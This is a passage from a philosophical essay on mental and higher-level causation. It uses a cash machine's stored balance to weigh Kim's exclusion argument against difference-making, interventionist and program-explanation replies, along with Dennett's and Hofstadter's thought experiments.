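The principle of causal inheritance, which Kim applied to pain, implies that the balance has exactly the causal powers of the charges that realise it. The balance therefore helps to cause the payment because the charges do, though it adds no powers to theirs.

One cost is that "a balance of 120" is no longer a single property with its own causal powers. On Block's reading of Kim, functional terms are only labels that pick out different physical properties in different systems. Citing a functional property as a cause also risks triviality. Block's example is dormitivity. If it means "having some property that causes sleep", we learn very little when told that a pill's dormitivity made someone sleep. If it means whatever property of the pill causes sleep, it picks out a chemical property, which could be the cause. Similarly, if a balance of 120 is by definition a state that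 makes the machine pay out 80, citing it as the cause of the payment tells us little.

Inheritance also seems to give the balance too many powers. Charge leaking from the cells warms the chip slightly, but it would be odd to say that the customer's balance warms it. Sydney Shoemaker proposed that a higher-level property has only some of its realiser's powers. The balance would then have the power to affect the subtraction, a power all its realisers share, but not the power to warm the chip. On this view, the balance and its realiser are more like a part and a whole than two competing causes.

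### Accepting both causes

One could also accept both the balance and the charges as causes and deny that this is a problem. The two are not independent, because in a working computer those charges must make up a balance of 120, and no balance can exist without a realiser. So it is no coincidence that every payment from every cash machine has both causes, as it would be if they were independent, like the bonfire's switch and match.

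Kim objected that if both causes are sufficient, then in the situation most like the actual one but without the physical cause, the higher-level cause would produce the effect alone, and completeness would fail. Block replies that the most similar situation may contain a different realiser. If Cain and Abel had eaten the same diet for ten years, but made of different individual molecules, Cain would presumably still have strangled Abel. Computers replace their electrons far more often. If the cells had not held exactly these charges, they would probably have held slightly different ones that also stood for 120, and the payment would still have had a sufficient physical cause.

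Kim also asks what causal work is left for a second cause to do. Block suspects that Kim is treating causal work as a fixed quantity, so that two sufficient causes would do 200 per cent of it. If causation depends on laws, and there are causal laws at several levels, we can't add up the work this way.

The metaphor is particularly misleading for a computer. The energy that turns the cash machine's motor comes from the mains, and the charges in memory only help to set the switches. Kroedel's *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* (2019) argues that theories of mental causation that require a transfer of some physical quantity conflict with empirical results. Still, anyone who thinks that causes produce their effects will favour the charges over the number as the cause.

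Accepting higher-level causes also means deciding how many to accept. Kroedel counts a property as a cause of a later event if the event would not have happened without it. Kroedel finds that, by this test, almost every property that supervenes on physical properties has physical effects. Helen of Troy's beauty, for example, helped to move the arrowhead that hit Achilles' heel. Kroedel regards this as an interesting result rather than a problem.

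### Denying that completeness rules anything out

Yates (2024), in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, argues that philosophers who derive exclusion from the completeness of physics have usually built exclusion into their formulation of completeness. Yates ranks four closure principles by strength.

| Principle | What it says | What it rules out in the bank's computer |
|---|---|---|
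| Causal closure | A physical event with a cause at some time has a sufficient physical cause at that time | A payment with no sufficient physical cause when the balance acts |
| Strong | The physical properties of that cause give it all the powers needed for the effect | Charges that suffice only by generating a balance with new powers |
| Very strong | Its basic physical properties, such as charge and spin, give it all those powers | Extra powers that come from any higher-level property, even a physical one |
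| Super-strong | In addition, properties do no causal work except by giving things powers | Any causal work for the balance |

Only the super-strong principle leaves a higher-level property with nothing to do, and Yates thinks simple physics refutes it. The example is the way forces combine. Suppose two charges each push an electron with a force of size $F$, and the angle between the forces is $\theta$. The total force is

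$$F_{\text{total}} = 2F\cos(\theta/2).$$

If the two forces on the electron, each of size $F$, point the same way, the total is $2F$. If they are at 120 degrees to each other it is $F$, and if they are opposed it is zero. The charges generate the two forces, but a full explanation of what the electron does must also include how the forces combine. Yates argues that this depends partly on higher-level properties, which generate no force of their own but help determine the result. If so, either basic properties don't supply all the powers, or there is more to causation than supplying powers.

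One could reply that the angle depends only on where the charges are, and Yates includes spatial relations among the likely basic properties. Yates therefore has to find something else that governs how forces combine, and looks for it in the debate about where the symmetries of space and time come from. But whatever governs this is presumably the same whether a computer stores 120 or 50.

Yates claims only that a bank balance could have a causal role. Even if that is right, someone would still have to show that being a balance of 120 helps determine what the forces do, over and above the positions of the charges.

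### Does the argument prove too much?

Every special science refers to some properties that are not microphysical. If the exclusion argument shows that balances have no effects, it seems to show the same for genes, earthquakes and inflation. It may also rule out the causes that Kim's followers put in the balance's place. "The charge in a memory cell" describes a great many electrons, so by the same argument the electrons, rather than the charge, may be the cause.

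Block argues against the exclusion principle using a possibility that Kim himself raised, that every kind of particle may consist of smaller ones with different properties, without end. If each level takes causal power from the one above, power would "drain away into a bottomless pit", in Kim's phrase, and nothing would cause anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer ever causes death, since physicists don't know whether there is a bottom level. Any court would reject this argument, and Block thinks we should reject the exclusion principle for the same reason. Defenders of completeness can't simply reply that physics has found the bottom level, because the Core Theory is designed to work whatever happens above its energy cutoff.

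Kim had replied in 1998 that supervenience relates properties of the same thing, not large things to small ones. Socrates's pain, the state of his neurons and the chemistry of his brain are all properties of Socrates, so causal power cannot drain from him to his atoms through supervenience. Block answers that causal power can still drain from one of Socrates's properties to another.

Kim's other reply relies on what he called micro-based properties. Something has a micro-based property if it consists entirely of parts with certain properties, arranged in a certain way. Being water is an example, if being water just is being made of H₂O molecules. The two are then one property, so neither can take causal power from the other. On this view, the charge in a memory cell keeps its causal power because it is nothing but a certain number of electrons in a certain place. Kim took up the problem again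 in *Blocking causal drainage and other maintenance chores with mental causation* (2003), which appeared in the same issue of the journal as Block's paper.

Block's main objection is that identities of this kind fail when the same property can have more than one composition. Diamond is a crystal and glass is not, but both are rigid, and the same law of angular momentum applies to a spinning disc of either. Kim usually splits such properties. Jade is two minerals, and a law about pain that holds for humans may fail for Martians with different brains. But it's hard to see why we should split rigidity when one law covers both cases. The balance of 120 is more like rigidity than like jade, because engineers make its realisers interchangeable.

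The drainage argument also has a gap. For power to drain from one level to the next, the lower level must contain a sufficient cause, and intermediate levels often don't. Chemistry can't account for a memory error that happens because an atomic nucleus in the chip's packaging decayed. If there is no bottom level, perhaps no level is complete, in which case step 3 fails. If there is a bottom level, we can apply the argument directly to it, and everything above would lose its causal power unless it was identical to some arrangement at the bottom.

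### How the realiser got there

Ellis and Drossel briefly discuss a standard statement of the exclusion problem: if a physical property P realises a functional property M and produces the behaviour, M seems to play no causal role. They reply that this leaves out how P came to realise M. For them, M is an algorithm such as Bubblesort, and P came to realise it through downward causation, since neither chance nor physical law would have brought this about.

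Ellis and Drossel explain well why the charges and circuits are there, but Kim asks what causes the payment, given that the charges are already in memory. Suppose a terrorist wires a bomb to a car's ignition and the driver later turns the key. Dretske would call the driver's action the triggering cause of the explosion and the terrorist's wiring a structuring cause. Programmers and engineers are structuring causes of the payment, and an explanation that left them out would miss something important, but the balance of 120 is supposed to be a triggering cause.

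Whether a balance causes a payment and whether its realiser has a higher-level cause are questions that can have different answers. If an account holds 50 and a stray particle flips the bit for 64, the balance becomes 114, and the machine will pay out 80. No deposit or decision produced that balance. It still triggers the payment if any balance can, although its realiser has no higher-level cause. And if balances never trigger anything, being produced by a deposit or decision doesn't change that.

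The answer about history doesn't escape exclusion either. The programmer's keystrokes were physical events, and if they had sufficient physical causes, Kim can run the same argument on the programmer's intention. Ellis and Drossel can block the argument by denying that physics is complete, but that denial is enough on its own, so they don't need the history of the realiser.

*Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* argues that no physical level is causally closed by itself, because every level contributes and the outcome would not occur "if they were not all there". The payment would indeed not occur without every level, since we can't remove the balance without changing the charges. But this follows from supervenience, and it would be true even if the charges were sufficient for the payment.

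### Program explanation

In 1990 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed that a property can be relevant to an effect without causing it. Suppose that a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. One fast-moving molecule causes the crack by breaking a bond in the glass, but the water's temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit called an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen while the hardware carries them out.

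The balance fits this description well. As long as the circuits work, a balance of 120 ensures that the memory contains some set of charges that will let the subtraction finish without a borrow. The charges then drive the circuit, so they do the causing, as Kim holds, but the outcome did not depend on those particular electrons.

Abbott, in *Abstractions and implementations*, reaches a related view from computer science. He calls downward causation "a zombie idea" and would replace it with "downward entailment". He cites Putnam's example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. The atoms do all the pushing whichever explanation we give, but a quantum-mechanical explanation would cover only one peg, one hole and one way of holding the peg, whereas a geometrical one covers every peg and hole of those shapes and sizes.

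Yates reports that Kim dismissed accounts of this kind as a "free lunch", and Yates is now inclined to agree. The complaint is fair if the aim was to give the balance causal power of its own, since Jackson and Pettit give it none. Their account also faces a version of the drainage problem. The charge in a cell may itself only ensure that some electrons or other cause the effect, and if there is no bottom level, perhaps nothing causes it.

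Program explanation is more useful against a version of exclusion about explanations. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, states this version as the claim that if one set of properties gives a complete causal explanation of an event, no other properties causally explain it. If a program explanation counts as causal, this claim is false. The charges can be sufficient to cause the payment, and it can still be right to say that the machine paid because the balance covered the request.

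But Jackson and Pettit's condition is easy to meet. A balance of exactly 120 ensures the payment, but so does any balance of at least 80, and so does a balance of 120 in an account opened on a Tuesday. We need something more to explain why the day of the week is irrelevant.

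## Causes as difference-makers

If we require a cause to make a difference to its effect, we can rule out the day of the week on which the account was opened, since the machine would also have paid if that day had been a Wednesday. Philosophers who hold that physics is complete and that the balance is still a cause mostly rely on this requirement.

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated the idea that causes are difference-makers with a pigeon that pecks at red things and nothing else. Someone shows the pigeon a crimson target, and it pecks. Crimson is a shade of red, so the target's being crimson was enough to make the pigeon peck, but a scarlet target would have worked too. Yablo therefore thought the redness was the cause. On this view, causes should be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to account for the effect but no more.

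### Two conditions

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), turn proportionality into a pair of conditions. A property F makes a difference to a property G if

- every relevantly similar situation with F has G (call this the presence condition), and
- every relevantly similar situation without F lacks G (the absence condition).

Their example is a drug that cures patients at doses of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. The difference-maker is a dose of at least 150 milligrams. "More than 50 milligrams" is not specific enough to be the cause, because 100 would have failed, and "exactly 150" is too specific, because 200 would also have worked.

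We can apply the same test to the cash machine, keeping the request at 80 and the limit at 100.

| Candidate cause | With it, does the machine always pay? | Without it, does the machine always refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly these charges in the eight cells | Yes | No, slightly different charges would also store 120 |
| A balance of exactly 120 | Yes | No, 119 is enough |
| A balance of more than 50 | No, 60 is too little | Yes |
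| A balance of at least 80 in an account opened on a Tuesday | Yes | No, any other day would do |
| A balance of at least 80 | Yes | Yes |

The exact charges are sufficient for the payment but don't make the difference between payment and refusal. List and Menzies conclude that Kim's exclusion principle is false if causes are difference-makers, because it allows a merely sufficient condition to exclude a genuine cause.

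The fact that the stored balance was exactly 120 is not a difference-maker, for much the same reason that the charges are not. If the balance had not been 120, it might have been 119, and the machine would still have paid. The difference-maker is the fact that the balance was at least 80, a condition met by 176 of the 256 numbers that eight bits can store.

### The balance as a variable

One could accept this result and say the cause was that the balance was at least 80, which is still a higher-level cause. But the memory stores a number, not the fact that the number is at least 80, and the stored number was supposed to be the cause.

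A better answer is to treat the balance as a variable with 256 possible values, instead of asking whether the account has or lacks the property of holding 120. On Woodward's interventionist theory, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Let $b$ be the balance, and let $y$ be 1 if the machine pays and 0 if it refuses. For a request of 80,

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b \geq 80,\\ 0 & \text{if } b < 80.\end{cases}$$

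Changing $b$ from 120 to 119 makes no difference to $y$, but changing it from 120 to 50 does, and one such change is enough to make $b$ a cause of $y$. In *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, Kroedel reasons the same way about a dart. If the balloon would not have burst had I thrown the dart differently, my throw caused it to burst, whatever would have happened if I hadn't thrown at all. In ordinary language, we can say that the machine paid because the balance was 120 rather than 50, but not because it was 120 rather than 119.

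The exact number also matters to other effects, such as what the machine stores after the payment. It stores 40, but would have stored 39 if it had started with 119. For the outcome "the machine pays and 40 remains", a balance of exactly 120 meets both of List and Menzies's conditions. In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward replies to Hitchcock that proportionality is about how fully a causal claim represents the range of dependency relations. By that standard the exact number is a better choice than "at least 80", because it accounts for what the machine does with every request and what it stores afterwards.

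Interventions also separate the stored number from what the bank owes the customer. Normally the two match, so the machine pays when the bank owes at least 80 and refuses when it owes less. But if a technician overwrites a stored 120 with 50, the machine refuses even though the bank still owes 120. The number is a cause of the payment, and the debt affects the payment only if it affects the number.

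However, if we treat the charges as a variable too, they also pass Woodward's test. If we replaced them with charges that store 50, the machine would refuse. So the number counts as a cause, but it no longer excludes the charges.

The number and the charges still differ in one respect. Let $r$ be the exact state of the cells and $b(r)$ the number it stores. As long as the chip is working properly,

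$$y(r) = g(b(r)),$$

where $g$ is the rule that pays at 80 or above. Once we fix the balance, no further change to the charges affects the payment. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Engineers bring it about deliberately when they design memory circuits. It is a good reason to leave the exact charges out of an explanation, but they can still be causes.

### When a balance excludes its realiser

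List and Menzies also work out when a higher-level difference-maker excludes its realiser. Suppose that M, a balance of at least 80, makes a difference to the payment, and that N, the exact pattern of charges, realises M. N meets the presence condition because any situation with those charges has a sufficient balance. So N can fail only the absence condition.

If N had been absent, M might have been absent too, and the machine would have refused, or M might have had a different realiser. N is therefore a difference-maker only if the machine refuses in all the closest situations without N in which M still holds. If the machine pays in even one of them, M excludes N. List and Menzies then call the relation between M and the payment realisation-insensitive, because it still holds under small changes in how M is realised.

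This reverses Kim's argument, since the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. A lower-level cause can also exclude a higher-level one. The current in the cells warms the chip by a precise amount, and slightly different charges would have stored the same balance but warmed the chip by a different amount. The balance fails the presence condition for that precise effect, while the charges may meet both conditions. So the balance doesn't inherit all the effects of the charges that realise it.

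An experiment on monkeys shows the same pattern as the payment. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded neurons that encode where a monkey intends to reach, and their program predicted with 67.5 per cent accuracy which of eight targets it would choose. The program used average firing rates, and many different firing sequences have the same average. List and Menzies argue that the intention, not the exact sequence, caused the reach.

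Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, points out that List and Menzies have to deny that every physical effect with a cause has a microphysical cause. This means giving up a version of completeness that requires a microphysical difference-maker for every effect. But the charges and the rest of the machine are still sufficient for the payment, and the physical state still fixes what happens.

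One could restore that version by counting "some pattern of charges that stores at least 80" as a microphysical property. The balance is at least 80 exactly when one of these patterns is present. Kroedel uses this kind of equivalence to argue for higher-level causes. If none of the patterns had been present, the machine would have refused the payment, so the payment depends on the balance. It hardly matters whether we call this property physical, since the patterns are grouped together because they all store a large enough number.

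### Which situations are similar?

The theorem depends on which situations count as closest. In Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, the actual situation is closer to itself than any other situation is. The claim that the machine would have paid if the balance had been more than 50 would then be true simply because the balance was more than 50 and the machine did pay, so the presence condition would rule nothing out. List and Menzies therefore allow other situations to count as equally close. Jäger objects that this adds an unexplained free parameter to the theory.

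The choice of which situations count as relevantly similar matters even in eight bits of memory. If only situations in which at most one bit of 01111000 changes are relevantly similar, the possible new balances are 248, 56, 88, 104, 112, 124, 122 and 121, and only 56 leads to a refusal. A 1 in the cell for 64 is then a difference-maker, and so is "at least 60" or any other threshold from 57 to 88. If we consider all 256 balances instead, the cell for 64 fails both conditions, and 80 is the only threshold that passes. The microphysics of the chip doesn't determine which range to use, though the bank's purpose in writing the program suggests the wider one.

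Another of Jäger's objections uses a variant of Yablo's pigeon example. Scientists have only two discs, one crimson and one blue, and pick the crimson one at random. If the target had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked. So crimson passes the absence condition, although the particular shade seems as irrelevant as before.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the cash machine reads a chip that stores 120 as charge or a disk that stores 50 magnetically. It reads the chip and pays. Had it not read a 120 stored as charge, it would have read 50 and refused, so "120 stored as charge" meets both conditions. But the storage medium doesn't matter. To fix this, Jäger develops another idea of Yablo's and asks whether the effect would still have occurred if the specific property had been absent but the more general one present. A magnetically stored 120 would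 also have led to payment, so storage as charge was not required. Under this stricter test, a difference-maker and its realiser can never both cause the same effect. This is close to Kim's principle, but in this example the balance excludes the charges as causes.

### Changing the balance without changing the charges

In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Michael Baumgartner argues that the technician who overwrites 120 with 50 has not intervened on the balance, according to the definitions in Woodward's 2003 version of the theory. Under those definitions, an intervention on the balance may affect the payment only through the balance, and it must be independent of any cause that affects the payment by another route. The test must also hold other variables in the model fixed.

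Overwriting 120 with 50 changes the charges in three cells, and those charges affect the payment. Because the charges make up the balance rather than cause it, their route to the payment counts as a separate one. No possible change to the balance avoids that route, and no one can hold the charges fixed while changing the balance. It follows that the balance causes nothing. Leaving the charges out of the model doesn't avoid this conclusion, because Woodward's definition of an intervention applies to every cause of the payment, including those the model omits.

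Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind rest on mistaken assumptions about causal testing. In the amended theory, an intervention on a higher-level variable may also change its realiser, and the test doesn't have to hold the realiser fixed. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which helps to prevent it. Nobody can change the total while holding both parts fixed, but that doesn't show that the total has no effect on the heart.

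Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, answers that this example is too easy. The total is just the sum of its parts, so the parts can't distort a test of the total. But non-reductive physicalists take a mental property to be more than its realiser, so a change in behaviour might be due entirely to the realiser.

Baumgartner also compares two causal diagrams, one in which a mental state and its realiser both cause an action and one in which only the realiser does. The only test that could distinguish them is to change the mental state while holding its realiser fixed, which is impossible. Woodward thinks that if no intervention could distinguish the diagrams, they don't represent different causal structures. Baumgartner replies that drawing the arrow from the mental state to the action is then just a convention, and that drawing as few arrows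 as possible would be an equally good one. Baumgartner's later paper *The Inherent Empirical Underdetermination of Mental Causation* (2018) concludes that there can be no empirical evidence that a mental property has effects if it supervenes on physical properties without being reducible to them.

This objection has less force against the balance than against the mind. If $q_k$ is the charge in cell $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when that charge is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, the stored number is

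$$b = \sum_{k=0}^{7} 2^k s_k.$$

In this machine the balance is a function of the charges, just as total cholesterol is a function of its two parts, so Woodward's reply works well for the balance. But the reply works because the balance here is nothing beyond the charges, so it does not support the claim that the balance has powers the charges lack.

Baumgartner shows that, even under the amended definitions, a higher-level variable directly causes only the first physical step outside its realiser. For the balance in the cash machine, that step is the signal from the memory to the comparison circuit. If an engineer holds that signal fixed, changing the balance makes no difference to whether the motor starts.

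*Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (2024) tries to block Baumgartner's argument by weakening the dependence of higher levels on lower ones, so that a physical state only makes a mental state probable. That may be worth considering for minds, but it would be strange to think that the physical state of a memory chip only makes it probable that the chip stores a particular number.

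### Choosing the variables

Proportionality favours general causes, but it is hard to say how general a cause should be. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, notes that proportionality is an addition to Woodward's 2003 theory. Franklin-Hall extends the pigeon example to a cause with four alternatives: a red target, food, a tickle under the chin or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum. If each of these would make the pigeon peck, the cause that covers all four is more proportional to the pecking than redness is. Several other philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, have raised this problem, according to Ezra Rubenstein's survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* (2024).

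The cash machine has the same problem. A short circuit in the transistor that feeds the motor might also start it, so "a balance of at least 80 or a short circuit" fits the motor's movement better than "a balance of at least 80". Similarly, if the memory holds a new balance of 40 after a request for 80, the old balance could have been 120 or 40, because the machine refuses the request when the balance is only 40 and leaves it unchanged. Over all 256 values, the difference-maker for a final balance of 40 is therefore "40 or 120".

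We could avoid such lists by restricting the variable. Suppose it has only two values, the exact charges that actually stored 120 and one exact pattern that stores 50. The first leads to payment and the second to refusal, so the exact charges now look perfectly proportional. To rule out this move, we have to require that the variable cover all the relevant situations, and then we need the lists again.

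Yablo and Jäger would penalise causes that are unnatural combinations of unrelated things. Woodward looks instead at how scientists choose variables. If two factors work through different pathways and someone could change either without changing the other, they should be separate variables. This rule works well for the short circuit, which bypasses the memory and the comparison. It is less clear how the rule applies to "40 or 120", since those are two values of one variable, but the program treats them differently, subtracting in one case and refusing in the other.

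Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take an interventionist view of computers and brains, and treat programs and circuits as causal models. They give an example in which two sets of variables describe the same computation. In a circuit with four inputs, one gate checks whether the first two match, another checks whether the last two match, and a third outputs 1 if the two checks agree. An alternative model computes the answer directly from all four inputs and then copies it to the output. This model also has a variable for whether the first two inputs match, but changing that variable does not affect the output.

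Geiger and colleagues show that one can translate each model into the other if one also translates the interventions. So whether the first match is a cause of the output depends on which changes count as basic interventions. On a real chip, the wiring helps settle this, because an engineer can force one gate's output to 0 or 1 and leave the others alone. A technician can also overwrite a bank balance at an identifiable place in memory. This makes the choice of variables less arbitrary than it is for beliefs or intentions, although someone still has to decide that eight particular cells belong together.

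### Causation or explanation?

Perhaps proportionality is a standard for good causal explanations rather than a requirement for being a cause. Baumgartner treats it as important for causal explanation but not as part of the definition of a cause. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, says that it is a matter of degree and that a causal claim can be true without it. Everyday language supports this, since we can truly say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock even though other poisons would also have killed him.

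If this is right, "the balance was 120" and a description of the exact charges can both be true accounts of what caused the payment. We could then use List and Menzies's theorem to choose which of the two to mention, but it wouldn't show that the charges aren't causes. The balance would still be a cause too, because it passes Woodward's basic test without any appeal to proportionality.

A drawback of this view is that it counts a large number of things as causes. Kroedel describes someone who is electrocuted while holding an aluminium ladder against a power line. The ladder's ability to conduct electricity is an obvious cause. But nearly everything that conducts electricity is also opaque, so if the ladder had not been opaque, the person would probably have survived. Kroedel accepts that the opacity is a cause, but one with little explanatory relevance. Anyone who agrees needs a separate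 account of what makes a cause worth mentioning. For computers, conditional irrelevance is plausibly part of that account.

Woodward's later work also weakens the claim that higher-level explanations are better in principle. Rubenstein explains that Woodward no longer requires different values of a cause to have different effects. A complete microphysical description would then satisfy proportionality best, but nobody has one, so the best explanations available in practice are higher-level. On this view, a bank's engineers would be right to talk about balances, but partly because they can't know all the microphysical details.

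Kim would say that this misses the point, because the exclusion argument is about production. List and Menzies object that Kim never explains what production is. If it means being sufficient in a wide range of circumstances, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his failure to become pregnant. That is a good objection to equating production with sufficiency, but it doesn't show that production is obscure in a computer, where an engineer can follow the current from the cells to the motor.

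The bank with a spare copy of the balance is a harder case for the difference-making account, because the main copy produced the payment but the spare would have produced it if the main copy had failed. List and Menzies set such cases aside. Causal modellers deal with them by holding the backup fixed. If the main copy had failed and the spare had stayed inactive, the machine would not have paid, so the main copy was a cause. This method gives the right answer, but to use it we must already know which part of the machine to hold fixed.

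Kim also appeals to a "perfectly intuitive" understanding of causation. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* reports three experiments that tested whether laypeople share this understanding, and found little support for Kim's view. Participants were willing to count both a higher-level property and its realisers as causes, and weren't troubled by the resulting overdetermination. They may be wrong, but Kim can't cite common sense as a reason to treat the number and the charges as competing causes.

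## Thought experiments about what a microphysical record leaves out

Suppose someone has a complete microphysical record of a computer's history and unlimited power to calculate. If physics is complete, this person ("the calculator") can account for every event in the machine, or at least for its probability. Several philosophers and scientists have described cases in which the calculator would still fail to understand something. The record may leave out only a pattern that many events share, or a mathematical fact that causes nothing, so these cases don't by themselves show that it leaves out a cause.

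### Dennett's two black boxes

Dennett (1992), in *Two Black Boxes*, tells a fable he first improvised in reply to a talk Kim gave at Harvard in 1990. A long copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. The red light flashes whenever someone presses *a*, and the green light whenever someone presses *b*. The amber light never seems to flash. Scientists run a few billion trials under varied conditions. They find that cutting the wire stops the effect, so they look for whatever passes along it.

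Each press sends a different string of 10,000 bits, although they expected something simple, such as a low voltage for *a* and a high one for *b*. Inside box B they find an ordinary computer with a huge program and a huge database. They can follow any string through a few billion operations to a final 1, which turns on the red light, or 0, which turns on the green. They understand every step, and the same string always gives the same colour.

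Next they disconnect box A and send strings of their own. Copies of old strings work as before, but if they change a single bit or send a random string, the amber light almost always flashes. Box A contains another ordinary computer, with a different make and program. It reads a fast clock at each press and uses the reading to vary how it composes the string, which is why the strings don't repeat.

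By now the scientists can explain every flash. They can also predict the colour of a new string, but only by working through everything box B would do with it. They don't know what the red strings have in common, or why button *a* almost always produces a red one. They have also found that about once in a billion trials, *a* produces a green string or *b* a red one.

Al and Bo, who built the boxes, then explain how they work. Each spent years filling a database with truths about everything from baseball to biology, and added a program that deduces further truths. Button *a* makes box A choose a statement that it has stored as true or can deduce, and send it as an English sentence in a standard character code. Button *b* makes it send a falsehood. Box B translates the sentence into its own language and checks it against its own database. Red means true, green means false, and amber means the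 string isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone can now compose a red string by writing "Whales don't fly", or a green one by writing "New York is the capital of Spain". The blemish presumably comes from the few sentences on which the two databases disagree.

Dennett grants that some "utterly inscrutable" description of the bits alone would also pick out the red strings. But he thinks only terms such as "true" and "sentence" can pick them out compactly, in a way that explains the pattern and lets people produce new examples.

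The calculator could try to do without those terms. There are about $2 \times 10^{3010}$ strings of 10,000 bits, and with unlimited computing power it could run them all through box B and list the red ones. It could also run box A from every clock reading and confirm that *a* almost always produces a string on the list. But the list covers only box B. Suppose a third programmer builds a box C, with another database of truths and another internal language. Anyone who knows that the red strings are true sentences will expect box C to sort strings in nearly the same way, while someone who has only the list will have to run the strings through box C to find out.

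So the scientists were missing a generalisation, but it's less clear that they were missing a cause. If Spain moved its capital to New York tonight, the string about New York would still produce a green flash until someone updated box B. The flash depends on what box B has stored at that moment, just as the cash machine responds to the stored number and not to the debt. The truth about whales had its effect earlier, by influencing what people observed and wrote, and so what Al and Bo typed. That shared origin is a cause of the agreement between the boxes. A microphysical history that went back far enough would contain it, though only as the movements of particles.

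Some philosophers in the fable conclude that the link between buttons and lights isn't causal. Others reply that pressing *a* causes the red flash as surely as turning the ignition key starts a car. This reply seems right. Someone who thinks physics is complete can accept it, since every press sets off a chain of physical events that ends in a flash.

### The domino that never falls

In *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter (2007) imagines a computer made of dominoes. Springs stand each domino up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run round loops, split and join. This network tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone sets up 641 dominoes in a reserved stretch and tips over the network's first domino. One loop tests whether 2 divides the number, another tests 3, and so on. If any loop finds a divisor, a signal knocks down a row that Hofstadter calls the divisor stretch.

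When the input is 641, that row never falls. An onlooker who doesn't know what the network is for points to a domino in the row and asks why it stays up. One answer is that the domino before it never falls. Hofstadter considers this correct but "myopic to the point of silliness", and prefers the answer that 641 is prime.

The physicist David Deutsch reviewed the book for *Physics World* in "Going loopy over consciousness" and saw "no escape from this argument". He holds that the most fundamental explanation of why the domino stands is that 641 is prime, and that it is "arbitrary and fallacious" to rank microphysical explanations above this one. He takes the example as support for the view that abstractions affect physical things, and complains that Hofstadter later abandons that view. Hofstadter says that consciousness can't push matter around, because physical law is enough to determine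 what matter does. Deutsch answers that physical laws can't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations.

Deutsch is right about laws, but a physicist who wanted to know what pushes a domino would look for another domino, not a law. And primality fails the interventionist test for a cause. If someone adds a domino to the input, making it 642, the divisor stretch falls, because 642 is even. That experiment changes how many dominoes there are, which is a physical fact. No experiment could keep 641 dominoes in place and stop 641 from being prime. The number of dominoes is therefore a cause of the outcome, and the primality of 641 is a mathematical constraint on what a working network can do with that number. (A gust of wind could still knock the divisor stretch over.)

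The constraint does explain something that the sequence of falls does not. Any number below 841 that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than 23, so nine divisions are enough to test 641. They leave remainders of 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 12, 14 and 20. A record of the dominoes would show these tests failing one after another. Because 641 is prime, there was no divisor to find, so a network that ran the tests in another order, or a silicon chip, would also have found none. The calculator can certainly work out that 641 is prime, but to apply this to the dominoes it must also recognise that a row of dominoes stands for a number and that the loops test for divisors. The example therefore combines a mathematical constraint with a generalisation across machines.

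### Sharing sweets

Mathematics has a purer role in the philosopher Marc Lange's example of why 23 strawberries can't be divided equally among three friends, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*. Ellis and Drossel discuss a version in which a grandmother can't share 20 sweets equally among three grandchildren, because 3 doesn't divide 20. Lange's *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013) argues that explanations of this kind are non-causal, and that the facts they rely on are necessary in a stronger sense than ordinary causal laws, so the grandmother would still fail if gravity were twice as strong.

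Ellis and Drossel reply that logic only partly decides the outcome. The grandmother may like one child less, think that the smallest can't eat as much, or want to reward good work at school. Ellis and Drossel are right that arithmetic leaves a great deal open. If the sweets are all alike and a child may get none, there are 231 ways to hand out all 20, and we know from arithmetic only that none of them is equal. If the children get 8, 7 and 5, we need to know the grandmother's preferences to explain why.

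But this doesn't turn the arithmetic into a cause. The preferences are ordinary causes, and whether they have sufficient physical causes is the old question about minds. The bank's case also involves both arithmetic and preferences. No machine, whatever it is made of, can take 80 from 120 and correctly record that 50 is left. But the bank's policy is the reason a machine won't pay out 80 from a balance of 50, and as Ellis and Drossel point out, a bank can agree to an overdraft.

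Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account doesn't capture the direction of such explanations. Suppose the grandmother did share all her sweets equally among the three children. The same arithmetic implies that she didn't start with 20, but the equal shares don't explain why she didn't. Something besides arithmetic must give the explanation its direction, and the obvious candidate is that she had the sweets before she shared them. This may make the explanation less purely mathematical than Lange thinks, but it is no reason to call the number 3 a cause.

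### Putnam's peg

Putnam's peg, a cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch, goes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. Geometry explains why. However the cube is turned before it is pushed straight ahead, its shadow covers at least 0.88 square inches, and the round hole has an area of only 0.79 square inches. The explanation also requires the peg and the board to be rigid, since a soft rubber peg might squeeze through. Rigidity is a physical property with effects, so this case, unlike the sweets, isn't purely mathematical.

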